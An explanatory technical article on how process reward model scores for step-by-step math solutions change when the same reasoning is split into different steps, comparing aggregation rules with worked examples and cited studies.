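# How Process Reward Model Scores Change When the Same Reasoning Is Cut into Different Steps

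## What a step is and how step scores become one solution score

A process reward model (PRM), usually a fine-tuned language model, scores the intermediate steps of a written solution. Some papers call it a step-level verifier. An outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole solution. Researchers developed PRMs mainly for mathematics, where a language model writes out its reasoning line by line and one error can make every later step wrong. Many uses of a PRM need one score per solution, so a formula combines the step scores. Before a PRM can score the steps, someone has to decide where each one ends.

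Suppose a model is asked how far a train travels in 4 hours if it covers 150 km in 2.5 hours at the same speed. It answers, "The speed is 150 / 2.5 = 60 km/h. In 4 hours the train covers 60 × 4 = 240 km. The answer is 240." This solution has three steps if there is a line break after every sentence, but only two if the first two sentences share a line. The words, numbers and inferences are the same in both versions, so a score that measures the quality of the reasoning should not change. In practice it can change, because the formula combines two numbers instead of three, and because the PRM may return different numbers once the line break is gone.

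### What goes into a PRM and what comes out

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a solution as a sequence of k steps, S = (s₁, …, sₖ), and a PRM as a function that maps this sequence to k numbers between 0 and 1. The way a solution is cut into steps is therefore part of the input, and the definition allows a PRM to score the same text differently when it is cut differently.

In the most common design, a step's score depends on the problem and on everything up to the end of that step, but not on what follows. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) writes this score as rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ)), where x is the problem, f is the trained network and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The survey calls such models discriminative. A generative PRM first writes a short critique of the step and then scores it,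 often by comparing the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no".

A boundary marker signals the end of a step, and papers use different ones. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treated each new line as a step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) did the same, taking the PRM's prediction after the last token (word or word fragment) of every line. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) split solutions at blank lines instead. A four-line derivation with no blank lines therefore counts as four steps under the first rule and one under the second.

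Other formats put visible labels around the steps. The verifier prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) numbers them "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and requires a list with one validity score per number. A prompt in *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) encloses each paragraph in tags and numbers the paragraphs from 1. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) insert a special marker after each step and take the score at that position.

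The model that writes the solution usually determines where the step markers go. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on step rewards for models that reason about images, lists three strategies from earlier work: fine-tuning the writing model to produce explicit delimiters, splitting the text according to the model's confidence in its next token, and applying a simple rule such as starting a new step at each line break or full stop. It describes the simple rules as more common. The writing model produces the delimiters, line breaks and full stops, so it also determines how many scores the PRM gives its solution. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their writing model for one pass over correctly solved problems, only so that it would put its steps on separate lines.

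Moving a boundary can change the PRM's input, depending on how boundaries are marked. If a program only picks the positions at which to take scores, the text stays the same. If line breaks mark the boundaries, joining two steps removes a character. With numbered labels, joining two steps also changes every later label ("Step 3" becomes "Step 2"). With inserted markers, joining two steps removes one from the middle of the input, so the network computes all later scores from a slightly different sequence.

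### Five aggregation rules

An aggregation rule is the formula that turns the step scores r₁, …, rₖ into one solution score. Five rules matter here. The right-hand column shows each rule's result for the three-step version of the train solution, using the invented step scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, rₖ) | 0.60 |
| Product | r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ | 0.43 |
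| Mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k | 0.77 |
| Geometric mean | (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)^(1/k) | 0.76 |
| Last score | rₖ | 0.80 |

The minimum uses only the lowest step score, while the last-score rule uses only the final one. With the mean, high scores on good steps can offset a low score on a bad one. The geometric mean is the product adjusted for the number of scores, and a single very low score reduces it more than it reduces the mean. The effect of changing k follows algebraically from each rule and differs a good deal between them.

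Only the product has a direct justification in probability theory. Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and computed it by multiplying the step probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also multiplies step scores, each of which is the probability that the step contains no error given the question and the text so far. Multiplying scores this way requires values between 0 and 1. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* uses a prompt that requests values from −1 to +1, and a product on that scale would be meaningless because two completely wrong steps would multiply to a perfect +1.

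Lightman and colleagues also tried the minimum. Their annotators could label a step positive, negative or neutral, so they tested both rules with neutral steps counted as positive and then as negative. For each of 500 test problems, the PRM chose among 1,860 sampled solutions. With neutral steps as positive, it chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. With neutral steps as negative, the minimum did better, at 77.8% against 77.4%. The best and worst of the four results differ by only four problems, far too few to recommend a rule. Lightman and colleagues kept the product and noted that it creates "a slight bias against solutions with a larger number of steps", but they didn't measure that bias.

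Later work did not settle on their choice. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the minimum and cited Lightman and colleagues, who had presented it only as the alternative. Zeng and colleagues consider the minimum, the mean and the last score, but not the product. Li and colleagues' baseline, a standard PRM, selects solutions by the mean.

### Two readings of a step score

This variety is partly justified because a step score of 0.6 means different things in different PRMs. A correctness score is the probability that this step is correct, given the steps before it. A prefix-value score is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far. On a hard problem, a correct first step should get a correctness score close to 1, but its prefix value may be 0.2 if most attempts go wrong later. A wrong step can also have a low correctness score and a high prefix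 value if the model is likely to recover from the mistake.

A PRM trained on human labels scores whether each step is correct. For the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues had annotators judge individual steps, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They supervised the PRM only up to the first incorrect step, so it learns roughly the probability that a step is correct given that every earlier step was. Multiplying step scores to get a solution score requires these conditional probabilities.

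Uesato and colleagues also used human annotators but chose a slightly different target. Their annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before it was labeled "correct", and that step and all later ones were labeled "incorrect". A model trained on these labels estimates whether all the steps so far are correct, so its last score already covers the whole solution. Multiplying the k cumulative scores would count the first step k times.

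Prefix values come from Monte Carlo rollouts, which are continuations that a language model samples from a partial solution up to a final answer. Wang and colleagues sampled eight per step and compared their answers with the known correct one. Their soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed. Their hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise, so two successes out of eight give a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. They trained their PRM on hard labels, mostly because these fitted a standard language-model training pipeline. Li and colleagues treat the fraction of successes among 16 continuations as a noisy estimate of the unknown true prefix value.

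Hard labels make the two readings harder to tell apart. If each continuation succeeds independently with probability q, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. For q = 0.2 this is 0.83, so a PRM trained on hard labels can return a high score for a text that usually leads to a wrong answer. This makes sense under one definition of correctness. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) observes that the literature had no formal definition of a correct step and proposes two axioms: if all steps are correct, the final answer is right, and if any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong. It follows that a step is correct as long as at least one correct solution contains it, and a hard label is a rough test of this. The second axiom is a strong assumption, however. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with correct answers by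 hand and found errors in the reasoning of a substantial share.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the meaning of the step scores should determine how they are combined. It is reasonable to take the product or minimum of correctness scores, but not of prefix values, because each prefix value is already a forecast for the whole solution and the values depend on one another. The last prefix value is the natural choice because it is based on the most text. Their experiments support this. For PRMs trained on rollouts, the last score selected better solutions than the product or the minimum, while the trend was the opposite for PRMs trained on labels from humans or from a language model acting as judge. Researchers still combine rollout-based scores in different ways. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, Li and colleagues take the average, and the main comparison table of Zhang and colleagues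 uses the product for every PRM, including those trained on rollouts.

### What the solution score is for

The first use of a solution score is best-of-N selection, in which a model samples N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the highest-scoring solution supplies the answer. Only the order of the candidates' scores matters for this use. N was 8 in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 256 in those by Wang and colleagues, and 1,860 in those by Lightman and colleagues.

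The second use is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model so that its outputs receive more reward. The policy is the language model that writes the solutions and may learn from the scores. Here the size of a score matters as well as its rank, and many methods give a reward for each step instead of using a single solution score. Uesato and colleagues treat each step as one action of the policy. In one of their methods, the policy proposes 96 candidates for the next line and the PRM picks the best, repeating until an answer appears or the solution reaches 15 steps. The policy then trains on the result. Wang and colleagues give a reward at the end of each step within proximal policy optimization, a widely used training algorithm. With this method, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *DeepSeekMath*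 (2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which the PRM attaches a reward to the last token of every step, so the number of rewards equals the number of steps, which varies between outputs.

### Cutting again and editing

Re-segmentation means moving, adding or removing step boundaries without changing the reasoning text. Two versions differ only in segmentation if they are identical once all boundary markers (line breaks, tags, "Step k" labels, special markers) are removed. The two versions of the train solution meet this condition.

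Editing changes the text itself, for example by inserting "Let me check this", deleting the line that computes the speed, or rephrasing "60 × 4" as "four times sixty". Some edits look like re-segmentation. Merging two steps into "The speed is 60 km/h, so in 4 hours the train covers 240 km" removes a calculation and adds a connective, and a language model told to present a solution in more steps will normally write new sentences to fill them. When a PRM's score changes after an edit, the change may be justified, since the new text may explain more or less than the old one. After a pure re-segmentation, there is no new reasoning to justify a change.

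## What splitting and merging do to minimum, product and mean

The mechanical effect of re-segmentation is the change in a solution's score due to the aggregation formula alone, under a stated assumption about the new steps' scores. The rescoring effect is any further change that occurs because the PRM's actual scores differ from the assumed ones. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) separates the same two effects for deleted steps.

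We can calculate the mechanical effect of splitting and merging with arithmetic alone, without running a PRM. The result depends on what scores we assume for the new steps a split creates, and an assumption that is reasonable for correctness scores makes no sense for prefix-value scores.

### Three ways to score the parts of a split step

Take a solution with the correctness scores 0.95, 0.80 and 0.95, whose middle step is a line with two calculations on it. A line break between the calculations gives the solution four steps. The outer steps keep their scores, and three simple assumptions are available for the two new ones:

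- Under the copying rule, both parts get 0.80. This is plausible if the PRM's doubt concerns something that the parts share, such as an unusual method.
- Under the multiplying rule, the two scores multiply to 0.80 in equal shares, so each part gets √0.80 = 0.894.
- Under the single-fault rule, all the doubt concerns one of the calculations, so one part gets 1.00 and the other 0.80.

| Aggregation rule | Before the split | Copying | Multiplying | Single fault |
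|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.722 | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.894 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Geometric mean | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The reasoning is identical in all four columns. The product changes only under the copying rule, where a single line break reduces it by a fifth. The minimum changes only under the multiplying rule. The mean and the geometric mean change under all three rules, falling with copying and rising with the other two. The last score does not change because this split does not affect the final step.

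If a correctness score is a probability, the copying rule cannot be right. A line with two calculations is correct only if both are, so its probability is that of the first being correct times that of the second being correct given the first. The copying rule gives both parts 0.80, which implies 0.64 for the whole line, but the PRM gave the line 0.80 when it was one step. Under the multiplying and single-fault rules, the two scores do multiply to 0.80. Uneven pairs in between can too, such as 0.85 and 0.94, whose product is about 0.80.

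Ordinary training does not force a PRM to satisfy this equation, however. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to maximize the likelihood of one label per step, which does not tie a line's score to the scores its halves would get. The labels can also violate the equation. Their labelling instructions call a step neutral if it is correct and easy to verify but does not advance the solution. Every part of a correct line is correct, but a line can advance the solution even if some of its parts do not. Suppose an annotator marks a line as positive because it restates an equation and then solves it. The restatement alone would be neutral, so if neutral counts as negative, a positive line has a negative half.

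The copying rule is therefore incoherent as probability theory and still possible as a description of what a trained network does.

### Splitting one step into m parts

Let a solution have n steps with product P, mean M and geometric mean G, and split one step with score s into m parts. The new cut has n + m − 1 steps. Under the copying rule, the split adds m − 1 further copies of s, which gives

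- new product = P × s^(m−1)
- change in the mean = (m − 1)(s − M) / (n + m − 1)
- change in ln G = (m − 1)(ln s − ln G) / (n + m − 1).

The formula for the mean comes from adding (m − 1)s to the old total nM, dividing by the new number of steps and subtracting M. The formula for the geometric mean comes from the same calculation on logarithms. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) prove an analogous theorem for inserted steps, and Zheng gives the corresponding algebra for deletions.

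Splitting a step into two that both keep its score lowers the product whenever that score is below 1, even if the step is good. Twenty steps at 0.98 have a product of 0.67, but cutting each of them in two lowers it to 0.45. A ten-step solution with nine steps at 0.98 and one doubtful step at 0.60 has a product of 0.50, so it ranks below the uniformly good solution before the split and above it afterward. Lightman and colleagues called the product's bias against longer solutions slight, which is true with few steps and scores very close to 1, but the bias compounds with every further step.

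Splitting a step moves the mean towards that step's score. In the example M is 0.90, so splitting the step at 0.80 lowers the mean and splitting a step at 0.95 raises it. Splitting the first step into two copies gives 0.9125, and ten copies give 0.9375. As the number of copies grows, the weak middle step counts for less and the mean approaches 0.95. Cutting the best steps finely and leaving the bad ones whole therefore raises the mean.

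Step scores are often averaged specifically to keep length from raising the reward. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a reward for agents that operate a computer, and it averages step scores instead of summing them so that a longer run earns nothing extra. A sum of positive scores grows with every added step. An average rises only if the added steps score above it, so averaging removes the gain from step count alone but leaves a smaller gain from adding steps that score above the average.

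Under the copying rule, splitting a step does not change the minimum, because it only adds a copy of an existing score. The last score also stays the same, even when the final step is split.

The results are quite different under the multiplying rule, where each of the m parts scores s^(1/m). The product is the same for every m. The minimum rises if the split step alone had the lowest score, because s^(1/m) is larger than s and approaches 1 as m grows. Four parts of the step at 0.80 score 0.946 each. Five parts score 0.956 each, and the minimum is then 0.95, the next-lowest score in the solution. Splitting the same step further doesn't change the minimum, but splitting the other steps as well would bring it closer to 1. Splitting can make a very bad step look tolerable, since ten parts of a step at 0.10 score 0.79 each.

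Under the multiplying rule, splitting a step with score s into m parts raises the original mean M when m × s^(1/m) − s is greater than (m − 1)M. This condition holds for the step at 0.80 in the example. When the scores are 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95, it fails for the middle step, and splitting that step in two lowers the mean from 0.667 to 0.633. Each half scores 0.32, and two scores of 0.32 pull the mean down more than one score of 0.10. As the number of parts grows, the mean eventually rises towards 1 in every case.

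Under the single-fault rule, splitting a step into m parts keeps its old score and adds m − 1 scores of 1. The product and the minimum stay the same. Whichever step is split, the mean rises by (m − 1)(1 − M)/(n + m − 1), where n is the original number of steps and M is the original mean. The last score changes only if the final step is split and the fault comes before its last part, in which case the last score becomes 1.

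### Merging steps with correctness scores

Merging reverses a split only if the merged step gets the score that the original step had before the split. If two steps have scores a and b, the merged step's score is a × b under probability theory, but a PRM might instead return the lower of a and b. Taking the lower score reverses a split made by the copying rule, and either method reverses a split made by the single-fault rule.

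If we merge the first two steps of the example and score the merged step a × b, the scores become 0.76 and 0.95. The product stays at 0.722, but the minimum falls from 0.80 to 0.76 and the mean from 0.90 to 0.855. If the merged step instead gets the lower of the two original scores, the scores become 0.80 and 0.95. The minimum then stays at 0.80, while the product rises to 0.76 and the mean falls to 0.875.

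If a solution is scored as a single step, all five aggregation rules return the same number. If the scores obey probability theory, this number is 0.722, the probability that the whole solution is correct. Cutting the solution into more steps doesn't change the product, but it raises the geometric mean from 0.722 for one step to 0.897 for three, 0.968 for ten and 0.989 for thirty. The mean is never below the geometric mean, so it also approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. The minimum can rise too if the doubt is spread over several steps, or it can stay at the score of a single fault that can't be split. For a PRM with accurate correctness scores, then, only the product estimates a quantity that doesn't depend on how the solution is cut.

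### With prefix values, a cut chooses where to read

A prefix-value score belongs to a position in the text, regardless of how many steps precede it. As long as the boundary markers do not affect the PRM's computation, moving a boundary changes only the position at which a score is taken for aggregation. A split adds a score at a position inside the old step and leaves the existing scores unchanged. The copying, multiplying and single-fault rules do not apply to these scores.

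Suppose a PRM would return scores of 0.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 at five possible step boundaries in a solution, the last at the end of the text. The table compares three ways of cutting this solution into steps.

| Boundaries | Readings used | Minimum | Product | Mean | Geometric mean | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.205 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.95 |
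| Second and fifth | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| Third and fifth | 0.5, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.725 | 0.689 | 0.95 |

With boundaries after the second and fifth positions, the solution seems strong throughout because the drop to 0.5 falls in the middle of a step, where scores are not read.

Adding boundaries can never raise the minimum or the product of prefix values. Let B be the set of boundaries in a coarse cut, and let B′ be the set in a finer cut that keeps all of them and adds others. The minimum over B′ includes every value in B, so it cannot be higher than the minimum over B. The product over B′ is the product over B times the added values, each at most 1, so it cannot be higher either. Merging removes boundaries, so it can never lower the minimum or the product. No such result holds for the mean or the geometric mean. Going from all five boundaries to two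 raises the mean in one case of the table and lowers it in the other.

Splitting a step may raise the minimum when correctness scores multiply, but may lower it when the scores are prefix values. A researcher therefore has to know what the scores mean before working out whether a finer cut favours or harms a solution.

### How often there is a dip to hide

Some dips are unavoidable if the prefix values are accurate. The current prefix's value is the average of the next values over all the continuations the model might write. If some possible next steps would raise the value, others must lower it, and the solution the model actually writes may contain several steps that lower the value before it recovers.

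Measurements show the same thing. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports pass rates for partial solutions that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-2.5-1.5B, wrote for the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The pass rate is the share of continuations from a given point that succeed, so it directly estimates the prefix value. In successful solutions it generally rose towards 1, with occasional reversals. In unsuccessful ones it stayed low and fluctuated widely. In the successful solutions, most changes in the pass rate between points where the model corrected itself were small, some were negative and a few were large gains. The readings were about 1,000 tokens apart, so a dip and recovery between two readings would not appear. But pass rates from a limited number of continuations are noisy, and some of the small reversals may be sampling error.

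Noise alone can lower the minimum score when a solution is cut into more steps. Suppose the true prefix value is 0.8 everywhere and the score at each step boundary is the fraction of eight independent continuations that succeed. Each score then has a 20% chance of being 0.625 or lower. The chance that at least one score is that low is 36% with two boundaries and 90% with ten. A trained PRM smooths out much of this noise, and its errors at neighbouring positions are probably similar, so the real effect should be smaller but in the same direction.

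The type of training label also matters. Math-Shepherd is less sensitive to hidden dips than its use of the minimum suggests, because its hard labels need only one success in eight continuations. If a PRM reproduced the probability of a positive label exactly, it would score a prefix value of 0.5 as 0.996, and the dip in the table would almost disappear. It would still score a prefix value of 0.05 as 0.34. Under hard labels, the minimum therefore depends on where the boundaries fall only when the solution passes through a point from which recovery is very unlikely.

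Zhang and colleagues found that for four open-source PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score was at the final step in more than 40% of responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. If the other scores stay fixed, merging earlier steps in such a response leaves the minimum unchanged, because the lowest score remains in the list, but the product still rises.

### Whether hiding a dip is a mistake

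*Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately merges steps in PRM training data because language models often write steps that add no new information. The method combines neighbouring steps in windows of a fixed size and gives each merged step the label of its last original step. In the paper's example, steps 4 and 7 of a seven-step solution are wrong, and the model recovers from the first error before it makes the second. With a window of four, the first merged step ends at step 4 and gets the label "wrong". With a window of three, step 4 is merged with steps 5 and 6 and the result gets the label "correct", so the coarse labels no longer show the error in step 4. Hu and colleagues also train the PRM on the original single steps, where that error is still labelled.

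Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, regard this as an advantage. They add merged pairs of neighbouring steps to the training data so that the PRM learns to credit a later step that repairs an earlier mistake. In their view, an ordinary PRM penalizes the mistake without accounting for the repair. They also expect the merged pairs to reduce label noise where step boundaries are unclear. At test time, their model still scores one step at a time.

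Their argument is convincing when a solution contains an error that is later noticed and corrected. The final reasoning is sound, and a minimum of 0.5 from the middle of the text is little indication of its quality. The argument is less convincing when the value recovers by luck, for instance because two sign errors cancel. A coarse cut raises the minimum in both cases, since the readings on either side of the dip are the same. If repaired errors should not lower the score, the PRM or the aggregation rule should ensure this under every cut, not only when a line break happens to be missing.

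With fixed prefix values, the last score stays the same however a solution is cut, because every cut has a boundary at the end of the text. Like Zhang and colleagues, two earlier papers found that the last score works well when scores are prefix values. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compares the minimum, product and last score for a verifier trained on soft rollout labels, and found that selecting solutions by the last score worked best. Earlier work had favoured the minimum, and the paper attributes the disagreement to the soft labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the last score works much better for PRMs trained on labels like Math-Shepherd's than for those trained on human labels.

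Using only the last score ignores the intermediate scores. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* acknowledges that this amounts to using a PRM as an outcome reward model. Its PRM still outperformed an actual outcome reward model, which suggests that training on steps can help even when the intermediate scores are not used. If the scores rate each step's correctness, the last score is a poor choice however stable it is, because it measures only whether the final step follows from the earlier ones.

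### Dividing by the number of steps

An obvious way to correct the product's bias against longer solutions is to divide its logarithm by the number of steps. Researchers in image captioning and machine translation met the same problem with sentences. *Guiding Long-Short Term Memory for Image Caption Generation* (2015) explains that the logarithm of a word's probability is negative, so a longer caption gets a lower total and the search favours short ones. One of its remedies divides the total by a power of the caption's length. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a simple version that divides by sentence length, and says that Wu and colleagues (2016) added an adjustable exponent.

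Zheng writes the corresponding family for step scores as

L_α = (ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln rₙ) / n^α.

With α = 0, this is the logarithm of the product. With α = 1, it is the logarithm of the geometric mean, so it ranks solutions in the same order as the geometric mean. Exponents between 0 and 1 partially correct for the number of steps. The values below are for the solution with scores 0.95, 0.80 and 0.95. Values closer to zero are better.

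| Exponent | Before the split | Copying | Multiplying or single fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (product) | −0.326 | −0.549 | −0.326 |
| α = 0.5 | −0.188 | −0.274 | −0.163 |
| α = 1 (geometric mean) | −0.109 | −0.137 | −0.081 |

No exponent gives the same value in all three columns. If the parts multiply to the step's old score, the total stays the same and only the divisor grows, so splitting raises the overall score at every positive exponent and leaves it unchanged only at α = 0. Under the copying rule, splitting lowers the overall score at α = 0, and the exponent that would exactly cancel this drop depends on which step is split. It is about 1.81 for the step at 0.80 and about 0.51 for a step at 0.95. A copied split leaves the geometric mean unchanged only if the step's score equals that mean. Zheng makes the same point about deletions.

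The geometric mean stays the same, as people expect, when every step is split into the same number of parts and each part gets the original step's score. So does the ordinary mean. In both cases the total (of log scores for the geometric mean, of scores for the ordinary mean) grows by the same factor as the number of steps. This may explain why both means seem fair to long solutions. Real cuts are rarely this even. For example, a rule based on line breaks may cut the algebra into many short steps and leave a paragraph of explanation whole.

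A correction based on the number of steps cannot work for prefix values. Cutting after the second and fifth positions and cutting after the third and fifth both give two steps, so the divisor is the same for any exponent, but the products are 0.855 and 0.475. The products differ because the boundaries are in different places, which the step count does not reflect.

The comparison with translation is also weaker than it looks. Once the vocabulary is fixed, a translation system can change the number of words only by writing a different sentence, whereas re-segmentation can change the number of steps while the text stays the same. Normalization was designed to compare texts of different lengths, which is a different problem.

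*Grounding the Score* (2026), which concerns PRMs that check reasoning about images, still uses the geometric mean as its main solution score because one very low step score pulls it down, as a single false premise should. The geometric mean was the best or close to the best of several rules for choosing among eight samples. But the size of this effect depends on how the reasoning is cut. Step scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95 have a geometric mean of 0.45. If a finer cut gives thirty steps with the same product, the geometric mean is 0.92, which barely reflects the false premise.

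The final table gives the direction of change for scores strictly between 0 and 1. Merging means undoing a split under the same assumption, and "either way" means the direction depends on the numbers.

| Aggregation rule | Score reading | Splitting | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Correctness | Multiplying: same or higher. Copying and single fault: same | Multiplying: same or lower. Copying and single fault: same |
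| Minimum | Prefix value | Same or lower | Same or higher |
| Product | Correctness | Copying: lower. Multiplying and single fault: same | Copying: higher. Multiplying and single fault: same |
| Product | Prefix value | Lower | Higher |
| Mean | Correctness | Copying: towards the split step's score. Multiplying: either way. Single fault: higher | Copying: away from that score. Multiplying: either way. Single fault: lower |
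| Mean | Prefix value | Either way | Either way |
| Geometric mean | Correctness | Copying: towards the split step's score. Multiplying and single fault: higher | Copying: away from that score. Multiplying and single fault: lower |
| Geometric mean | Prefix value | Either way | Either way |
| Last score | Correctness | Same, unless the final step is split: then same or higher | Same, unless the final step is merged: then same or lower |
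| Last score | Prefix value | Same | Same |

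## How the verifier's scores change when step boundaries move

A real PRM doesn't have to follow the copying, multiplying or single-fault rule. It processes the text again with the new boundaries, and it may give half a sentence a low score or change its score for a step whose own boundaries didn't move.

### Separating the formula from the verifier

Suppose a researcher re-cuts a solution and runs the PRM on both versions. Let A be the aggregation rule, r the step scores for the old cut and r′ the step scores for the new one. Let ρ be the scores that a named assumption, such as copying, gives for the new cut. The total change is then

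A(r′) − A(r) = [A(ρ) − A(r)] + [A(r′) − A(ρ)].

The first bracket is the mechanical effect under the named assumption, and the second is the rescoring effect.

Suppose we split the middle step of the earlier solution, which scored 0.95, 0.80 and 0.95. Copying the 0.80 to both halves lowers the mean from 0.900 to 0.875, so the mechanical effect is −0.025. If the PRM instead returns 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the mean is 0.900, so the rescoring effect is +0.025 and cancels the mechanical effect.

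| Aggregation rule | Assumption | Mechanical effect | Rescoring effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Copying | −0.025 | +0.025 | 0 |
| Mean | Single fault | +0.025 | −0.025 | 0 |
| Product | Copying | −0.144 | +0.072 | −0.072 |
| Product | Single fault | 0 | −0.072 | −0.072 |

All four rows describe the same PRM output. With the mean, the solution score doesn't change when the steps are cut differently, but with the product, the same four scores lower it by a tenth. An unchanged solution score is therefore weak evidence that step boundaries don't affect the verifier's step scores. The rescoring effect can even change sign depending on the assumption, so a figure for it means little unless the researcher also states the assumption.

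For prefix-value scores, the natural assumption is that the score at a given position in the text stays the same when other step boundaries move. If two steps merge, ρ is then the old list with one score removed, so the mechanical effect can be calculated from scores the PRM has already returned. Splitting a step requires a new score from the PRM, so it is easier to start from the finest cut and merge.

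### A boundary in mid-thought

The solution to the train problem begins "The speed is 150 / 2.5 = 60 km/h." If a boundary falls after the equals sign, the first step contains no claim that could be right or wrong, so it is unclear what its correctness score should be. A PRM might score it near 1 because it contains no mistake, or give it a low score because hardly any step in the training data ended with an equals sign. The next step starts with "60 km/h", so a wrong quotient would count against that step instead.

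A low score at a boundary in the middle of a calculation isn't always a verifier error, because a prefix that ends at the equals sign still has a value. Suppose the writing model gets this division right nine times in ten, and the final answer is correct exactly when the division is. The prefix value is then 0.9 before the quotient appears and 1 after a correct quotient. Adding a boundary at the equals sign therefore lowers the minimum score of a flawless solution from 1 to 0.9, even if the PRM scores every prefix correctly.

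In their survey, Zheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that cutting at line breaks or other fixed delimiters leads PRMs to penalize valid partial steps merely because the cut is syntactically awkward. Their example is program code, where constructs are nested and depend on one another. Scoring every line separates lines from the context they need, while scoring only whole functions gives too few scores to be useful. The argument is reasonable, but the passage includes no experiment or scored program to support it.

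The survey's one measurement of steps is of their length. In PRM800K, the standard deviation of length is 71.7 tokens at the step level and 50.6 at the level of whole solutions. The survey takes this as a sign that step-level rewards are noisier and easier to exploit with padding. These figures involve no PRM scores, so they cannot show that PRMs penalize fragments, and the claim about rigid cuts remains a hypothesis.

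### Training on one cut and scoring another

A PRM learns to score the kind of steps it saw in training. Zhang and colleagues split their training solutions at blank lines and computed the loss only on the last token of each step. The network can produce a score at any token, but training corrected only the scores at those positions. A score taken in the middle of a paragraph is therefore an extrapolation, though it may still be sensible because the network has processed the same text.

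The mismatch can arise even when the delimiter stays the same, because models differ in how often they use it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) met this problem while building *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest wrong step. Of the twelve language models that wrote the solutions, some used so many blank lines that the steps were short and logically incomplete, while others wrote long paragraphs that combined several pieces of reasoning.

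Zheng and colleagues therefore re-split the benchmark's solutions before the experts saw them. They replaced every line break with a space and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert blank lines while preserving the content. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they removed solutions whose final answer had changed. They re-split the solutions because they expected steps of uneven size to make it hard to hold the annotators to one standard.

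This procedure is almost pure re-segmentation, but in the printed example, a problem about the foci of an ellipse, the new version also uses different symbols to mark where formulas begin and end. Comparing PRM scores before and after would require undoing such changes first. The comparison would be worth making because the procedure gives two cuts of nearly the same text for solutions that models wrote naturally. The main results of *ProcessBench* cover only the re-cut versions, so they do not measure how far the scores moved.

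The benchmark scores show how PRMs perform on steps whose size Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose. A PRM trained on much shorter steps could do worse on them for that reason alone. *ProcessBench* attributes the weak results of PRMs trained on rollouts to their labels, which depend on the model that wrote the continuations and can mark faulty reasoning as correct when it reaches a correct answer. Both explanations are plausible. Zhang and colleagues found large differences between kinds of label when they held the solutions fixed, but the benchmark scores alone cannot rule out that segmentation also contributes.

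Explicit labels have a related weakness. *PRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training policies with step rewards, notes that splitting at the word "Step" works poorly when the model writing the solution hasn't learned to use that word at every stage. A long solution without the word would count as a single step. *PRPO* instead cuts where the model's uncertainty about the next token peaks, which gives several segments whatever the writing style. A PRM trained on steps separated by blank lines then has to score a kind of segment it wasn't trained on, unless it is also trained on segments cut the new way.

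### Earlier markers in the input

In the marker-based design of Li and colleagues, the score at the fifth marker depends on the problem, the first five steps, and the four earlier markers. They define the prefix value using only the problem and the steps, so an ideal PRM would ignore the markers, but a trained one can use them.

In all four parts of *ProcessBench*, solutions with an error have slightly more steps on average than correct ones, even after the re-cut. For problems from the MATH dataset, incorrect solutions average 6.8 steps and correct ones 6.0. For the harder Omni-MATH problems, the averages are 8.6 and 7.4. If a PRM's training data follow the same pattern, the number of step markers so far is a weak sign of an error, and the PRM may learn to use it. If it does, an extra line break near the start would lower later scores even though the reasoning is the same.

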